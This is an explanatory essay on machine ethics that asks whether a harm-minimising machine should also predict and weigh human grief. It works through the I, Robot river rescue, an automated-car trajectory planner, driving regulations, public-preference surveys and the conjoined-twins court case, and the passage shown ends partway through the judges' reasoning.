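# Can an AI anticipate and weigh human feelings when it chooses who is harmed?

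## A rescue robot's choice and the terms of the question

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines whose choices are morally acceptable, including choices about who gets hurt. One common proposal is to have the machine count deaths, injuries or lost years of life and pick the option with the smallest total. Critics think this count leaves out much of what people care about, and some would have the machine also predict and weigh how people would feel about each outcome.

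A scene in the 2004 film *I, Robot*, set in Chicago in 2035, illustrates most of the disagreement. A truck knocks two cars into a river. One car holds a police detective, Del Spooner, and the other holds a girl, who is 12 according to the Charlotte Lozier Institute's review of the film, *I, Robot (2004)*. A robot dives in, computes that Spooner has a 45% chance of survival and the girl 11%, and rescues Spooner. The girl drowns. Spooner has disliked robots ever since. He complains that she was "somebody's baby" and that "11% is more than enough – a human being would have known that."

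### Two readings of the complaint

In *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’*, the philosopher Christopher Grau (2009) is not entirely sure that Spooner's reaction makes sense, but he offers two ways to understand it.

Grau considers the possibility that the robot miscalculated, though he finds this reading "a bit of a stretch". The child has a long life ahead of her and is probably capable of great joy, while Spooner is cynical, grumpy and nearing middle age. Her death may hurt many friends and relatives, whereas Spooner has few friends, some disgruntled exes and one elderly grandmother. Grau compares rescuing her to a long-shot bet in poker that makes sense because the pot is so big. But her chance of survival was 11% and Spooner's was 45%, so saving her would have to be worth about four times as much as saving him.

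It also combines several different things in one sum. Counting years of life already gives a machine a reason to favour a child, even if it knows nothing about anybody's feelings. The girl's future joy is a feeling, but it is her own. Only the suffering of her family and friends is third-party grief, meaning the suffering that a death causes to people other than the one who dies, and only that matches the words "somebody's baby". Counting the girl's family in this sum also puts Spooner at a disadvantage, because he has so little family.

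Or perhaps the robot should not have been calculating at all. Grau thinks this is closer to Spooner's view, that being willing to calculate shows a kind of moral blindness, whatever numbers are used. His evidence is a later scene in which Spooner shouts at another robot, Sonny, to save the scientist Susan Calvin just as Sonny is about to help him defeat the computer that has taken over the city. Spooner believes the fate of humanity is at stake. No plausible calculation favours one woman over humanity, so Spooner would not give that order if he only wanted robots to calculate better.

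But the two scenes differ in a way that weakens the inference. Spooner is personally attached to Calvin, and his order shows partiality, which means giving more weight to one's own child, partner or friend than to a stranger. The girl in the river was a stranger to him. When he calls her somebody's baby, he is appealing to other people's attachment to her, which a machine could in principle include in its calculation. So the missing-grief reading may deserve more credit than Grau gives it, at least for the river scene.

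The two readings call for opposite repairs. If the robot's calculation left out grief, engineers could try to add it, and the questions would then be how well a machine predicts grief and how much that grief should count. If the robot was wrong to calculate at all, predicting grief better would only add to the calculation. The first reading needs testing largely by measurement, and the second largely by argument. Grau concludes that robots should not act as utilitarians towards people, but he bases this on individual rights, not on Spooner's complaint.

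### What a harm-counting rule leaves out

Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, distinguish their field, which deals with how machines behave towards people, from computer ethics, which has mostly dealt with how people use machines. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) questions whether machine ethics has a clear subject. It argues that weak notions of a machine "having an ethics" require so little, sometimes not even reflection, that the phrase loses its ordinary sense, while strong notions require artificial moral agents, which may not exist at present.

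That complaint about grand talk of ethical robots is fair, but it has limited force here. Anderson and Anderson distinguish doing the right thing from being responsible for it. Responsibility may require free will and intention, but a machine that lacks both can still act rightly or wrongly in the circumstances. We can therefore ask whether the robot should have swum to the other car even if we haven't decided whether it deserves blame.

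The philosopher James Moor distinguishes between implicit and explicit ethical agents. An implicit agent behaves acceptably because its designers constrained it, as a lift door reopens when it meets a hand. An explicit agent applies an ethical theory to its situation. *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* (2026), which concerns how people might challenge a machine's moral decisions, limits itself to explicit agents because only they are presented as making such decisions. The film's robot looks like an explicit agent because it compares two outcomes and uses a principle to choose between them.

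That principle is a form of harm minimisation, the general aim of leaving people with as little harm as possible. A harm-counting rule is a fixed rule that pursues this aim by picking the action with the least expected harm, measured in deaths, injuries or life-years. To calculate expected harm, the machine multiplies each possible harm by its probability and adds the results. Harm-counting rules can disagree, since a rule that counts deaths treats the girl and the detective alike and a rule that counts life-years does not, but neither of these rules counts the harm to the girl's parents.

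Such a rule fits utilitarianism poorly. Utilitarianism, as Grau defines it, judges an act by the net happiness it produces, counting the happiness and suffering of everyone affected. Bereaved parents suffer, so a thorough utilitarian counts their grief. The film's robot, if it considered only the odds of survival, followed a much narrower rule. Grau can therefore describe the complaint that the robot calculated the wrong sum as a charge that it was a bad utilitarian. A critic who wants grief included in the sum may be asking for a more thorough utilitarianism, unlike a critic who objects to summing at all.

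A value-sensitive decision system bases its choice on a model of what people value or would feel, as well as on physical harm. Unlike a harm-counting rule, it needs a feeling predictor, which estimates how people would feel about a described or filmed outcome, and a combination rule, which turns predicted harm and predicted feelings into a choice. At the river, the predictor would have to estimate how the girl's parents would feel if she drowned, and how Spooner's grandmother would feel if he did. The combination rule would have to determine how much grief, if any, outweighs a 34-point difference in the chance of survival. The system can fail at either step, so a robot with an excellent predictor and a poor combination rule may choose worse than one that only counts harm.

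### Predicting feelings, weighing them and having them

Spooner says that a human being "would have known", but it is not obvious what the robot failed to know. His complaint does not distinguish three abilities: predicting what people will feel, giving those feelings weight in a choice, and having feelings oneself.

An agent can predict or have a feeling without weighing it in a decision. A chatbot can predict a mother's grief and describe it in detail without using that prediction to decide anything. A surgeon may feel dread about a patient's family but deliberately keep it out of the decision to operate. The scene leaves open the possibility that the film's robot knew the girl's parents would be devastated and gave that no weight. If so, the fault lay in its decision rule, and better prediction would not have changed its choice.

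Many people say that only a creature with emotions can appreciate the feelings of those its actions affect. In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, the Andersons reply that it is "very possible" that a well-trained machine could recognise people's feelings and include them in its calculations without having any of its own. They add that emotion often leads people to behave badly and that people favour themselves and those close to them, so an impartial machine might do better.

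The human defect the Andersons list is close to what Spooner shows when he orders Sonny to save Calvin, and Spooner would call it a virtue. Their claim is also about perceiving emotions, which is easier than what the robot has to do at the river. Nobody is grieving yet when it has to choose, and the parents may not know that there has been a crash. With no face to read, the robot has to forecast a feeling that will exist only if it makes a particular choice.

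The Andersons offer this as a possibility, but the robot they built does something more modest. They programmed Nao, a humanoid made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics, to remind patients to take their medication. According to Scientific American, a learning algorithm first derived a principle from cases in which people had already settled the right decision. The principle is that the robot should challenge a patient's refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. An overseer, typically a doctor, then gives the robot the time of the dose, the most harm that missing it could cause, the most good that taking it could do, and how long it would take for that harm to occur or that good to be lost. Nao uses this information to calculate how far it is meeting its duties to do good, prevent harm and respect the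 patient's autonomy. As these levels change, it waits, reminds the patient, or e-mails the overseer.

Nao is a borderline case because its choices respond to autonomy, which patients value, as well as to physical harm. But its designers chose that value and its place in the principle beforehand. Nao does not estimate how annoyed a particular patient is at a third reminder, or how her daughter would feel if the patient fell ill. It shows that a machine can weigh competing duties in a very small domain, but it gives no evidence that a machine can forecast grief.

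Emotion may also play a part in making decisions. The computer scientist Rosalind Picard argued along these lines in 1997, drawing on the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who found that people lacking emotion repeat the same bad decisions or cannot decide in good time. Anderson and Anderson reply that human evolution may have relied on emotion for this, but engineers can design a system to learn from errors and decide under time pressure by other means. Their reply seems right but incomplete. Damasio's patients are evidence about how human brains decide, and a robot that picks the larger of two numbers will not stall because it lacks emotion, but its numbers may still be wrong.

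The Andersons add that machines should not decide on their own where ethicists disagree about what is permissible. This restriction covers the river case, because ethicists disagree about how to weigh one person's grief against another's life. But if the robot waits for a human to decide, both people may drown, and whoever programmed it to wait will have chosen that outcome. The restriction works much better in a hospital, where there is usually someone to ask.

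### A similar name for a different thing

Value sensitive design sounds similar but is a method for human designers. Its practitioners' website, *About VSD*, traces it to the 1990s. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, defines a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", with examples ranging from children and friendship to morning tea. Designers who follow the method ask which values a technology touches, study the people affected through interviews, surveys and observation, and examine how the technology itself helps or hinders those values. They repeat these steps throughout the work. The people affected include indirect stakeholders, who never use a system but are still affected by it, as a drowned girl's parents would be by a rescue robot's choice.

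Friedman and colleagues mention an office notification service in which one person's wish for privacy overrides colleagues' wish to know what that person is doing. The designer settled that ranking while building the service, so the running service doesn't need to estimate how anyone feels. A value-sensitive decision system instead makes that estimate itself in each case.

Consulting people about a robot's rule is separate from building a robot that predicts their feelings. A company could interview hundreds of parents, conclude that they want a simple rule they can inspect, and install one that only counts harms. Another company could install a feeling predictor without consulting any parents. Consultation doesn't guarantee a good rule, but it gives people a chance to object before the robot has to choose whom to rescue.

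### Machines near such choices in 2026

The question applies to systems already in use as well as to robot lifeguards. Transplant services rank waiting patients by calculated scores, and some emergency departments use software that suggests how urgent a case is, though doctors and nurses normally make the decision. Someone deciding about a dying parent's treatment may also get advice from a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and answers questions in ordinary language. The LLM doesn't harm anyone directly, but it can influence the person's choice, partly through what it says about how relatives will feel.

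Automated vehicles come closest to the film, because they act within seconds and without a person at the wheel. They are also common. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports state data showing that Waymo, the American robotaxi company, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. In November the company paused driverless freeway rides across the United States after California regulators intervened. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the trigger was a run of incidents in construction zones, which looks like a problem of handling roadworks more than of choosing between victims. We can't tell from the ride count or the freeway dispute how the software would rank two people in danger, or whether it would take anyone's grief into account.

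German law bars automated vehicles from putting one human life ahead of another on the basis of personal characteristics, but it does not explicitly prohibit quantitative assessments, according to *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, a guide by the law firm CMS. This leaves some legal room for a car to compare numbers of people. There is probably less room for it to weigh grief, since predicting who would mourn, and how badly, would require facts such as a victim's age or whether she has children.

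## How a harm-counting rule chooses

The film never shows the robot's sum, but its two percentages are enough to reconstruct it. As a formula, the total that a harm-counting rule tries to keep lowest is:

expected harm = p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + … + pₙ × sₙ

Here p₁ is the probability that the action harms the first person, s₁ is the severity of that harm, and the sum includes a term for each person the action could affect.

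### The rescue in numbers

This calculation assumes that whoever the robot leaves behind is certain to drown, and it gives each death a severity of 1. If the robot swims to Spooner, he dies with a probability of 0.55 and the girl with a probability of 1, which makes 1.55 expected deaths. If it swims to the girl, the total is 0.89 + 1, or 1.89. A robot following the rule therefore swims to Spooner.

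A rule that counted expected years of life would still have chosen Spooner over the girl if he had 45 years left and she had 70. Going to Spooner would gain 0.45 × 45 = 20.25 expected life-years, while going to the girl would gain 0.11 × 70 = 7.7. Her remaining life is about 1.6 times as long as his, but her chance of surviving the rescue is only about a quarter of his. She would need about 184 years left for the expected gains to be equal.

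The break-even weight is how many times as much one person's life must count as the other's for the choice to change. Here it is 0.45 / 0.11, or about 4.1, whether the extra weight is for the girl's youth, her parents' grief or anything else. The robot should still go to Spooner if her life counts double or triple, but should go to her if it counts five times as much.

### How to measure severity

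Counting deaths is the simplest measure, but it leaves out nonfatal injuries, even a broken spine. Road-safety researchers often use the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which grades injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (most severe). They classify casualties by their worst injury, so "MAIS3+" means a maximum grade of 3 (serious) or higher. Counting life-years measures how much time a death takes away.

Health economists use the quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, to compare treatments that lengthen life with treatments that improve it. One QALY is a year in full health. A year in poorer health counts as a fraction, so ten years at a quality weight of 0.7 make seven QALYs. The weights usually come from surveys that ask people to value different states of health. A QALY count therefore reflects some human preferences, but only as averages set in advance.

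The choice of measure can change the answer. Suppose a car must steer left or right. Steering left has a 10% chance of killing a healthy 75-year-old with 12 years to live. Steering right would kill nobody, but has a 20% chance of permanently injuring a 25-year-old, who would then live another 55 years at a quality weight of 0.7.

| Measure | Steer left | Steer right | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
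| Expected deaths | 0.10 | 0 | Right |
| Expected life-years lost | 1.2 | 0 | Right |
| Expected serious or fatal injuries | 0.10 | 0.20 | Left |
| Expected QALYs lost | 1.2 | 3.3 | Left |

People have to choose which row to use before they apply the formula, so a rule that looks purely technical contains a judgement about how bad a lifelong injury is compared with a death late in life.

### A planner for automated cars

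Engineers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) have built something close to a harm-counting rule for cars. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023) describes software that chooses a car's path. The engineers wanted to treat ordinary driving as a way of distributing small risks, rather than focus on dilemmas in which a car must kill one person or another. A car travelling between a truck and a cyclist, for example, endangers the cyclist more if it keeps closer to the cyclist, and its own passengers more if it keeps closer to the truck.

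The software generates many possible paths and estimates each road user's risk on every one. It then sorts the paths by validity. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk is allowed only if no better kind of path exists. Among the best available paths, the software picks the one with the best score, which normally combines risk, progress and comfort. If no valid path remains, it considers only risk. It repeats this process ten times a second.

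Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. A neural network predicts where other road users will go, with a margin of uncertainty, and the software derives the collision probability from that. For harm, it first calculates how abruptly a crash would change a person's velocity, written Δv. This depends on the speeds, the angle and the two masses. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's velocity changes 15 times as much as the car's. A second formula turns this into a number between 0 and 1:

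H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The constants come from American crash records, with separate values for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. The term c_area reflects which part of the vehicle takes the impact. H is in effect the probability of a MAIS3+ injury, so it does not distinguish a serious injury from a death. Geisslinger and colleagues chose this because they did not want to decide in general whether death is worse than a lifelong limiting injury. They also left out age, gender and quality of life, which rules out life-years and QALYs.

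The risk part of the cost has four terms:

- The Bayes term is the average risk across all road users. It is the only term that is a harm-counting rule in this report's sense.
- The equality term is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- The maximin term is the worst harm that anyone could suffer on that path, however unlikely it is.
- The responsibility term subtracts part of the risk to people who created the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule. It can never subtract all of it.

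Each term has a weight, so the rule can choose a different path than a plain count would. Suppose one path gives a driver and a cyclist a risk of 2% each, and another gives the driver none and the cyclist 3.5%. A plain count would choose the second path, because its average risk is lower, at 1.75%. But the equality term adds a penalty for the gap between the two risks, which is 3.5 points on the second path and zero on the first. With weights of 0.53 for the average and 0.12 for equality, and ignoring the other terms, the first path scores 1.06 and the second about 1.35. The lower score wins, so the car would take the first path, which has slightly more total risk but doesn't put all of it on the cyclist.

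### What the simulations found

Those two weights come from Geisslinger's doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). He averaged 247 people's answers to an online survey, which also gave the maximin term a weight of 0.35. Most respondents were young men, and Germans were heavily overrepresented, so the weights don't represent any country's public. He then ran several versions of the planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenes and added up the harm from the crashes, scoring each injury on the same scale from 0 to 1.

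| Version | Harm to the car's occupants | Harm to everyone else | Part of that falling on pedestrians, cyclists and similar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk only (Bayes) | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Survey-weighted mix | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Own risk only (selfish) | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
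| No explicit risk term | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

The plain count had the lowest total harm and protected pedestrians and cyclists almost as well as the mix did. Adding the fairness terms raised total harm by about 2% and reduced harm to these vulnerable people by about 5%, a small difference given how few crashes there were. The selfish version did more than twice as much harm to them as the mix, although its total was only slightly higher. Maximin, which is meant to protect whoever would be worst off, did badly for every group, plausibly because it ignores how likely each harm is.

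A risk limit of one in 100,000 also reduced the mix's total harm, from 15.21 to 12.00. With a limit ten times stricter, total harm was 12.73. Geisslinger thinks harm was higher under the stricter limit because the other vehicles followed fixed scripts and would not brake for a car that slowed down or stopped.

Those scripts limit what the results show about real roads. Many of the scenes were difficult by design, and a human driver would often have reacted in time to avoid the crash. The responsibility term was not tested because it makes little sense when nobody else can respond. The table is better evidence of how the versions compare than of how many people each would hurt.

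According to TUM's *Autonomous driving* (2023), the researchers had by then tested the software only in simulation and planned to try it on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR. They also released the code. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) responded to the ethics in the same journal, in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, report the complaint that the planner takes some principles out of context and that these principles can conflict. The table supports the point about conflict, since the equality and maximin versions gave very different results.

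Tolksdorf and colleagues add their own objection, that the Munich planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may calculate that the move is safe, but the other driver can't predict what the car will do. They built a planner that also estimates how uncertain other road users are about the car, and ran it through 683 simulated scenes. When the planner balanced everyone's perspective, the car took on 7.5% to 8.7% more risk than a self-interested one, and the risk to each of the other road users fell by 8.4% to 22.3%. A version that used only the other road users' perspectives had the highest overall risk.

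The researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand because models that predict it are still rudimentary. Their planner takes limited account of other people's minds by estimating what they can anticipate, but it does not estimate whether they are frightened.

### What German and international rules allow

The Munich planner ignores age partly because of German guidelines for automated driving. An ethics commission appointed by the federal transport ministry published the 20 guidelines in 2017. The commission forbade distinguishing between potential victims by age, gender or other personal features. It also forbade counting human lives against each other and sacrificing bystanders. But it accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

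According to Geisslinger, whether a program may count people to reduce injuries depends on when the decision is made. While engineers are writing the program, nobody knows who will be in a crash, so a rule that reduces casualties can make everyone safer. Once the car is heading for particular people, choosing one victim to spare others would treat that person as a mere instrument, which violates the human dignity that the German constitution protects.

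He adds the strict condition that the program should reduce each road user's risk to the same extent. He thinks his planner meets this condition, but his own figures make that doubtful. Compared with the version that had no explicit risk term, the mix reduced harm to the car's occupants by 23% and harm to vulnerable road users by 81%.

The commission wrote its guidelines for cars. If they applied at the river, the robot could not count life-years, because it would have to use the girl's age. Counting deaths would need no personal information, but the robot already knows who is in each car, so the argument that relies on engineers not yet knowing the victims would no longer apply. The ban on sacrificing bystanders is less relevant here, though, because the robot is choosing whom to help and doesn't push anyone into the water.

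The German Act on Autonomous Driving of 2021 put much of this into law. According to Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*, an automated car needs an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. The Act also bans weighing lives by personal characteristics, as the CMS guide describes. As of 2026, a car in Germany therefore may not favour a pedestrian for being young, but it remains unclear whether it may favour three pedestrians over one.

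European Union rules from 2022 contain the same ban on using personal characteristics. Geisslinger notes that they also forbid a fully automated vehicle from putting its occupants' safety above that of people outside it, and require it to account for how vulnerable each road user is. A planner that considered only its occupants' safety would struggle to meet these requirements.

R157, a United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping systems, requires a swerve to be at least as safe for the occupants and other road users as braking. The swerve must not cause another collision in the vehicle's predicted path or force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard. Hölzer, who works on automated-driving ethics at Mercedes-Benz but writes in a personal capacity, argues that braking should be the default in any crash scenario. A car that swerves may encounter people it has not detected,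 or lose control after leaving the road. Current systems can't reliably detect age or gender and sometimes miscount the people in front of them.

This is a good argument against basing a decision to swerve on a fine comparison of lives. It applies less to most of what the Munich planner does, such as deciding how much room to leave a cyclist long before any crash is likely.

### Could an appetite for risk justify the 11% attempt?

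Spooner thought 11% was enough. One defense of his view is that weighting outcomes by their probability is only one reasonable attitude to risk, and a rescuer may have another.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma, writing for the London School of Economics, gives an example in which attitudes to risk matter. A rescue centre can send its team to one accident and save one person for certain, or to another with a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma sees nothing immoral or irrational in choosing the certain rescue if the centre faces this choice only once.

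The river case is different because neither rescue is certain and each can save only one person. If the two lives count equally, the robot is choosing between a 45% chance and an 11% chance of the same result. A cautious rescuer and a reckless one should both take the 45% chance, because no attitude to risk favours the smaller one.

An appetite for risk could change the choice only if saving the girl were worth more than saving Spooner. In the earlier figures, saving her is worth 70 years and saving him 45. A risk-seeking rescuer would give larger gains more than proportional weight, for example by squaring the years. But the rescuer would choose the girl only if they raised the years to a power above about 3.2, which is an extreme appetite for risk. Thoma observes that people facing important decisions are often averse to risk, which would favour Spooner even more strongly.

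Thoma concludes that designers who think about many machines at once have a strong reason to maximise the average number of people saved, even if an individual rescuer could reasonably be more cautious. In her example, someone who programs the rescue centre for 100 such accidents would save 100 people by always choosing the certain rescue and 150 on average by always taking the gamble. Always gambling would save fewer than 100 people in under 0.5% of cases. A company whose robots faced the river 100 times would save about 45 people with the film's rule and about 11 with Spooner's.

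Thoma does not think the designer's perspective is always right. But taking the individual rescuer's perspective wouldn't help Spooner, because the 45% chance is the better one even in a single rescue. He needs a reason why the girl should count more than four times as much as he does, or why the robot should not compare chances at all.

### The case for a fixed rule

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time for the same estimates and weights, so engineers can find out before a car is sold what it will do in a given scene. Geisslinger considered letting the planner choose at random between options, which some people regard as fair, but rejected the idea because it would be hard to justify passing over the path that looked best.

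A harm-counting rule is also easier to audit. The Munich planner's weights and its risk limit are numbers that a regulator can read, dispute and change. This matters because manufacturers have an incentive to protect the customers inside the car. Geisslinger found that the selfish and mixed planners chose paths so similar that they were hard to tell apart in any one scene, even though their totals for pedestrians and cyclists differed. A few test drives would probably not reveal the difference, so an auditor would need the code or a very large number of simulations. Even then, the neural network that predicts other people's movements is much harder to inspect than the formula that uses its predictions.

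A fixed rule is impartial in that it gives no extra weight to the rich, the popular or the manufacturer's friends. A rule that included grief would have to treat a person with a large, close family differently from a person with none. But the fixed rule can't guarantee equal protection, because it counts only the people the car detects. Hölzer points out that sensors have more trouble detecting small people, such as children, and that training data may underrepresent some groups.

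## What parents and others value beyond the count

Researchers have gathered evidence on both readings of Spooner's complaint. Some ask people whom a machine should spare. Their results would support Spooner only if the girl's life counted for at least 4.1 times as much as his. Others ask whether people want a machine to choose at all, and on what grounds.

### Whom the public would spare

The largest survey on the subject was an online game. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.61 million decisions from players in 233 countries and territories. Each scene showed a self-driving car that could not avoid killing someone, and the player chose which of two outcomes they preferred.

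Each session had 13 scenes, and each scene set one group of one to five characters against another. The software varied nine features, including the characters' age, sex, fitness, social status and number, and whether they were crossing legally. Because these features varied independently across millions of scenes, the researchers could estimate how much each one mattered on average.

Players were much more likely to spare the young than the old. The gap in probability was 0.49, about what would result if players spared the younger group in three scenes out of four. Only the preferences for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer were similarly strong.

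That figure compares young characters with elderly ones, and Spooner is not elderly, so it is less relevant to the river than it seems. When Awad and colleagues looked at characters who appeared alone, players spared a girl more often than an adult man or woman, but the gap was only 0.15.

Neither number measures how much more people value a child's life than an adult's. Someone who values the child's life slightly more would choose the same outcome as someone who values it a hundred times more. To distinguish them, researchers would have to find out how much people would give up to save the child, for instance by asking them to choose between a girl with an 11% chance of survival and a man with a 45% chance. The game made every death certain, so it could not include that choice.

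The preference for the young also varied across the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. When the researchers grouped countries with similar answers, the preference was much weaker in a cluster that included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and much stronger in one made up mostly of Latin American countries, France and French territories. It also tended to be weaker in collectivist cultures, which emphasise respect for older people. A manufacturer that programmed its robots to follow local opinion would probably have them favour the girl more in Latin America than in East Asia.

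Differences between individuals mattered much less. Among the 492,921 players who answered questions about themselves, income, education, religion and politics did not reverse any of the nine preferences.

The players chose to visit the website, so they weren't a representative sample of their countries. Awad and colleagues think they resembled the internet-connected, tech-savvy people likely to adopt driverless cars early, and warn policymakers against treating the results as conclusive. But they think governments that ignore the preference for sparing children, as Germany's guidelines do by forbidding distinctions by age, should expect a strong backlash if a car sacrifices children.

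The survey's characters had no families, which is its largest gap when it comes to Spooner's complaint. A player could see that a character was a girl, a doctor or a criminal, but not whether anyone would mourn her. We therefore can't tell from the survey whether people favour children because of the years they would lose, their helplessness, or their parents' grief. The survey also didn't test what happens when a character is the player's own relative. Awad and colleagues mention that this made little difference in their own earlier research, but only Americans took part.

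### Does the public want cars to notice age?

The game gave players no way to say that the car should ignore age. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether this mattered by asking 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed. Roughly half the participants had to choose between two groups, such as men and women. The rest could also choose to treat both groups equally.

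Participants who had to choose whom to save gave answers much like the game's, and 87.7% of them would save women over men. But when they could choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9% did. About 80% chose equal treatment for children and elderly people, the comparison closest to the river case. In another experiment, 89.9% of participants preferred a car that considers only features of the situation, such as how many people are in danger, over one that also considers who they are.

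Bigman and Gray use a thought experiment to explain why forced choices can mislead. If the game had made people choose between Black and white victims, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but that wouldn't mean people want cars to discriminate by race.

Awad and colleagues replied in the same journal that the wording had raised support for the equality option. The other two options mentioned killing children or killing elderly people, while the equality option mentioned only treating their lives equally. One could describe the same policy as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this objection and run a version in which the equality option mentioned killing. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore sex, fitness and status, but support for equality fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions.

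The reply also included new data from 585,531 players who, after the game, had adjusted sliders to show how much each feature should matter. They could set the age slider to the midpoint if they wanted equal treatment, but most still favoured the young. Their choices in the game had favoured high-status characters, but their slider settings mostly did not.

This is useful evidence, but each slider started roughly where the player's earlier choices put it, not at the midpoint. Players who had just saved several children therefore began from a setting that favoured children, which probably biased some answers towards the game's result.

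The two methods may also measure different things. Someone can look at a picture of a girl and an old man, want the girl to live, and still not want engineers to write a program that ranks pedestrians by age. Voters and judges often distinguish between a sympathetic case and a good rule in this way. If the rescue robot's designers followed the 80% who wanted equal treatment, the robot would ignore the girl's age, compare only the chances of survival, and swim to Spooner.

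### What people expect of a relative

Parents usually think they owe their child something they do not owe a stranger, and other people tend to agree.

McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020), in *What We Owe to Family*, studied how people judge someone who helps a relative or a stranger. They ran five online experiments with more than 1,300 volunteers, according to *What Makes a 'Good Samaritan' Good?*, a summary by the journal's publisher, the Association for Psychological Science.

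In *What We Owe to Family*, when the helper did not have to choose between a stranger and a relative, participants thought better of someone who helped a stranger than of someone who helped a relative, presumably because they expect people to help family. But when the helper could have helped either, participants judged those who helped the stranger less morally good and less trustworthy than those who helped the relative.

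The last experiment is the most relevant to machines. When it described people whose role required them to be impartial, participants preferred those who helped the stranger over those who favoured their family. So participants thought that only a person's own family owes them extra help, and that an official role can remove that obligation.

Observers would probably judge a father and a robot at the river differently. If the girl's father swam past her to reach a man with a better chance of surviving, many people would find it monstrous, whatever the odds. A rescue robot has no daughter, and its job resembles that of a lifeguard or a triage nurse, whom the public expects to be impartial. Philosophers who defend partiality usually defend a parent's reasons for favouring their own child, and those reasons don't automatically apply to anyone else who is nearby.

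The case would be harder if the girl's parents had bought the robot to look after her. They might reasonably expect it to act for them, as a nanny would, and to go to her first. The experiments can't settle this, because they tested judgements about people and mostly concerned ordinary help. But they suggest that who the robot works for could matter as much as its predictions about anyone's grief.

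### What parents would pay

Economists measure how much people value safety by finding out what they would pay to reduce a small risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $80 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk, together they would pay $8 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life, but it is not the price of any particular person's life.

Some surveys ask parents about risks to their children as well as to themselves, and the ratio between the answers implies a relative weight for a child's life. In *Valuing fatal risks to children and adults* (2010), James Hammitt and Kevin Haninger estimated values of $12–15 million for a child and $6–10 million for an adult. A child therefore counts 1.2 to 2.5 times as much, depending on which ends of the ranges are compared. In *Mortality Risk Valuation in Environment, Health and Transport Policies*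 (2012), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development recommended valuing a child's life at 1.5 to 2 times the adult value.

These weights are well below 4.1. If the girl's life counts twice as much as Spooner's, the robot should go to her once her chance of survival exceeds 22.5%, half of his 45%. At a weight of 2.5, the threshold drops to 18%. So parents' spending would justify accepting worse odds to save a child, but not odds as low as 11%.

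We have good reasons not to treat this as a measure of what the girl was worth to her parents. Families pay for safety out of limited incomes that also have to cover other things. The amount they would pay to avoid a tiny risk is weak evidence of what they would sacrifice to save a daughter trapped in a sinking car. Parents in the surveys also answer about their own children, whereas the robot has to choose between strangers.

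The figures may already include some of the parents' grief. A mother who pays more to protect her child is probably thinking partly of how she would feel if the child died. If a robot doubled the weight it gave the girl because of such surveys, and then added her parents' predicted grief, it could count some of that grief twice.

### The parents of Jodie and Mary

In 2000, English judges overruled two parents whose objection did not fit any of these weights. That August, a woman from the Maltese island of Gozo gave birth in Manchester to conjoined twins, whom the courts gave the pseudonyms Jodie and Mary. Mary's heart and lungs could not keep her alive, so she depended on Jodie's heart to pump blood for both of them. Doctors expected the strain to kill Jodie, and therefore Mary, within months. If surgeons separated the twins, Mary would die within minutes, but Jodie would probably live a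 long life.

A harm-counting rule clearly favors separating the twins, because one would die instead of both. The difference is even larger in life-years, since the operation would shorten Mary's life by a few months and could extend Jodie's by decades.

The parents refused. They were devout Catholics who loved both daughters and could not agree to kill one so that the other could live. They were prepared to leave the outcome to God. They also worried about how they would care for Jodie on Gozo if she survived with serious disabilities.

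The parents refused because they believed nobody should kill Mary, however much good it would do. Giving Mary's life more weight would misrepresent that refusal. If the operation shortened Mary's life by six months and gave Jodie 70 years, each month of Mary's life would have to count 140 times as much as a month of Jodie's, but the parents thought their daughters were equal.

The hospital asked the High Court for permission to operate, and the court granted it. The Court of Appeal upheld that decision in September. The judges did not simply compare one death with two, and they reached the same result by different routes:

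- Lord Justice Ward insisted that the twins' lives had equal value, and compared what the operation would do for each of them. He also thought the doctors could come to Jodie's defence, because supporting Mary was killing her.
- Lord Justice Brooke relied on the legal doctrine of necessity, which can excuse an otherwise unlawful act if it is the only way to avoid a greater evil.
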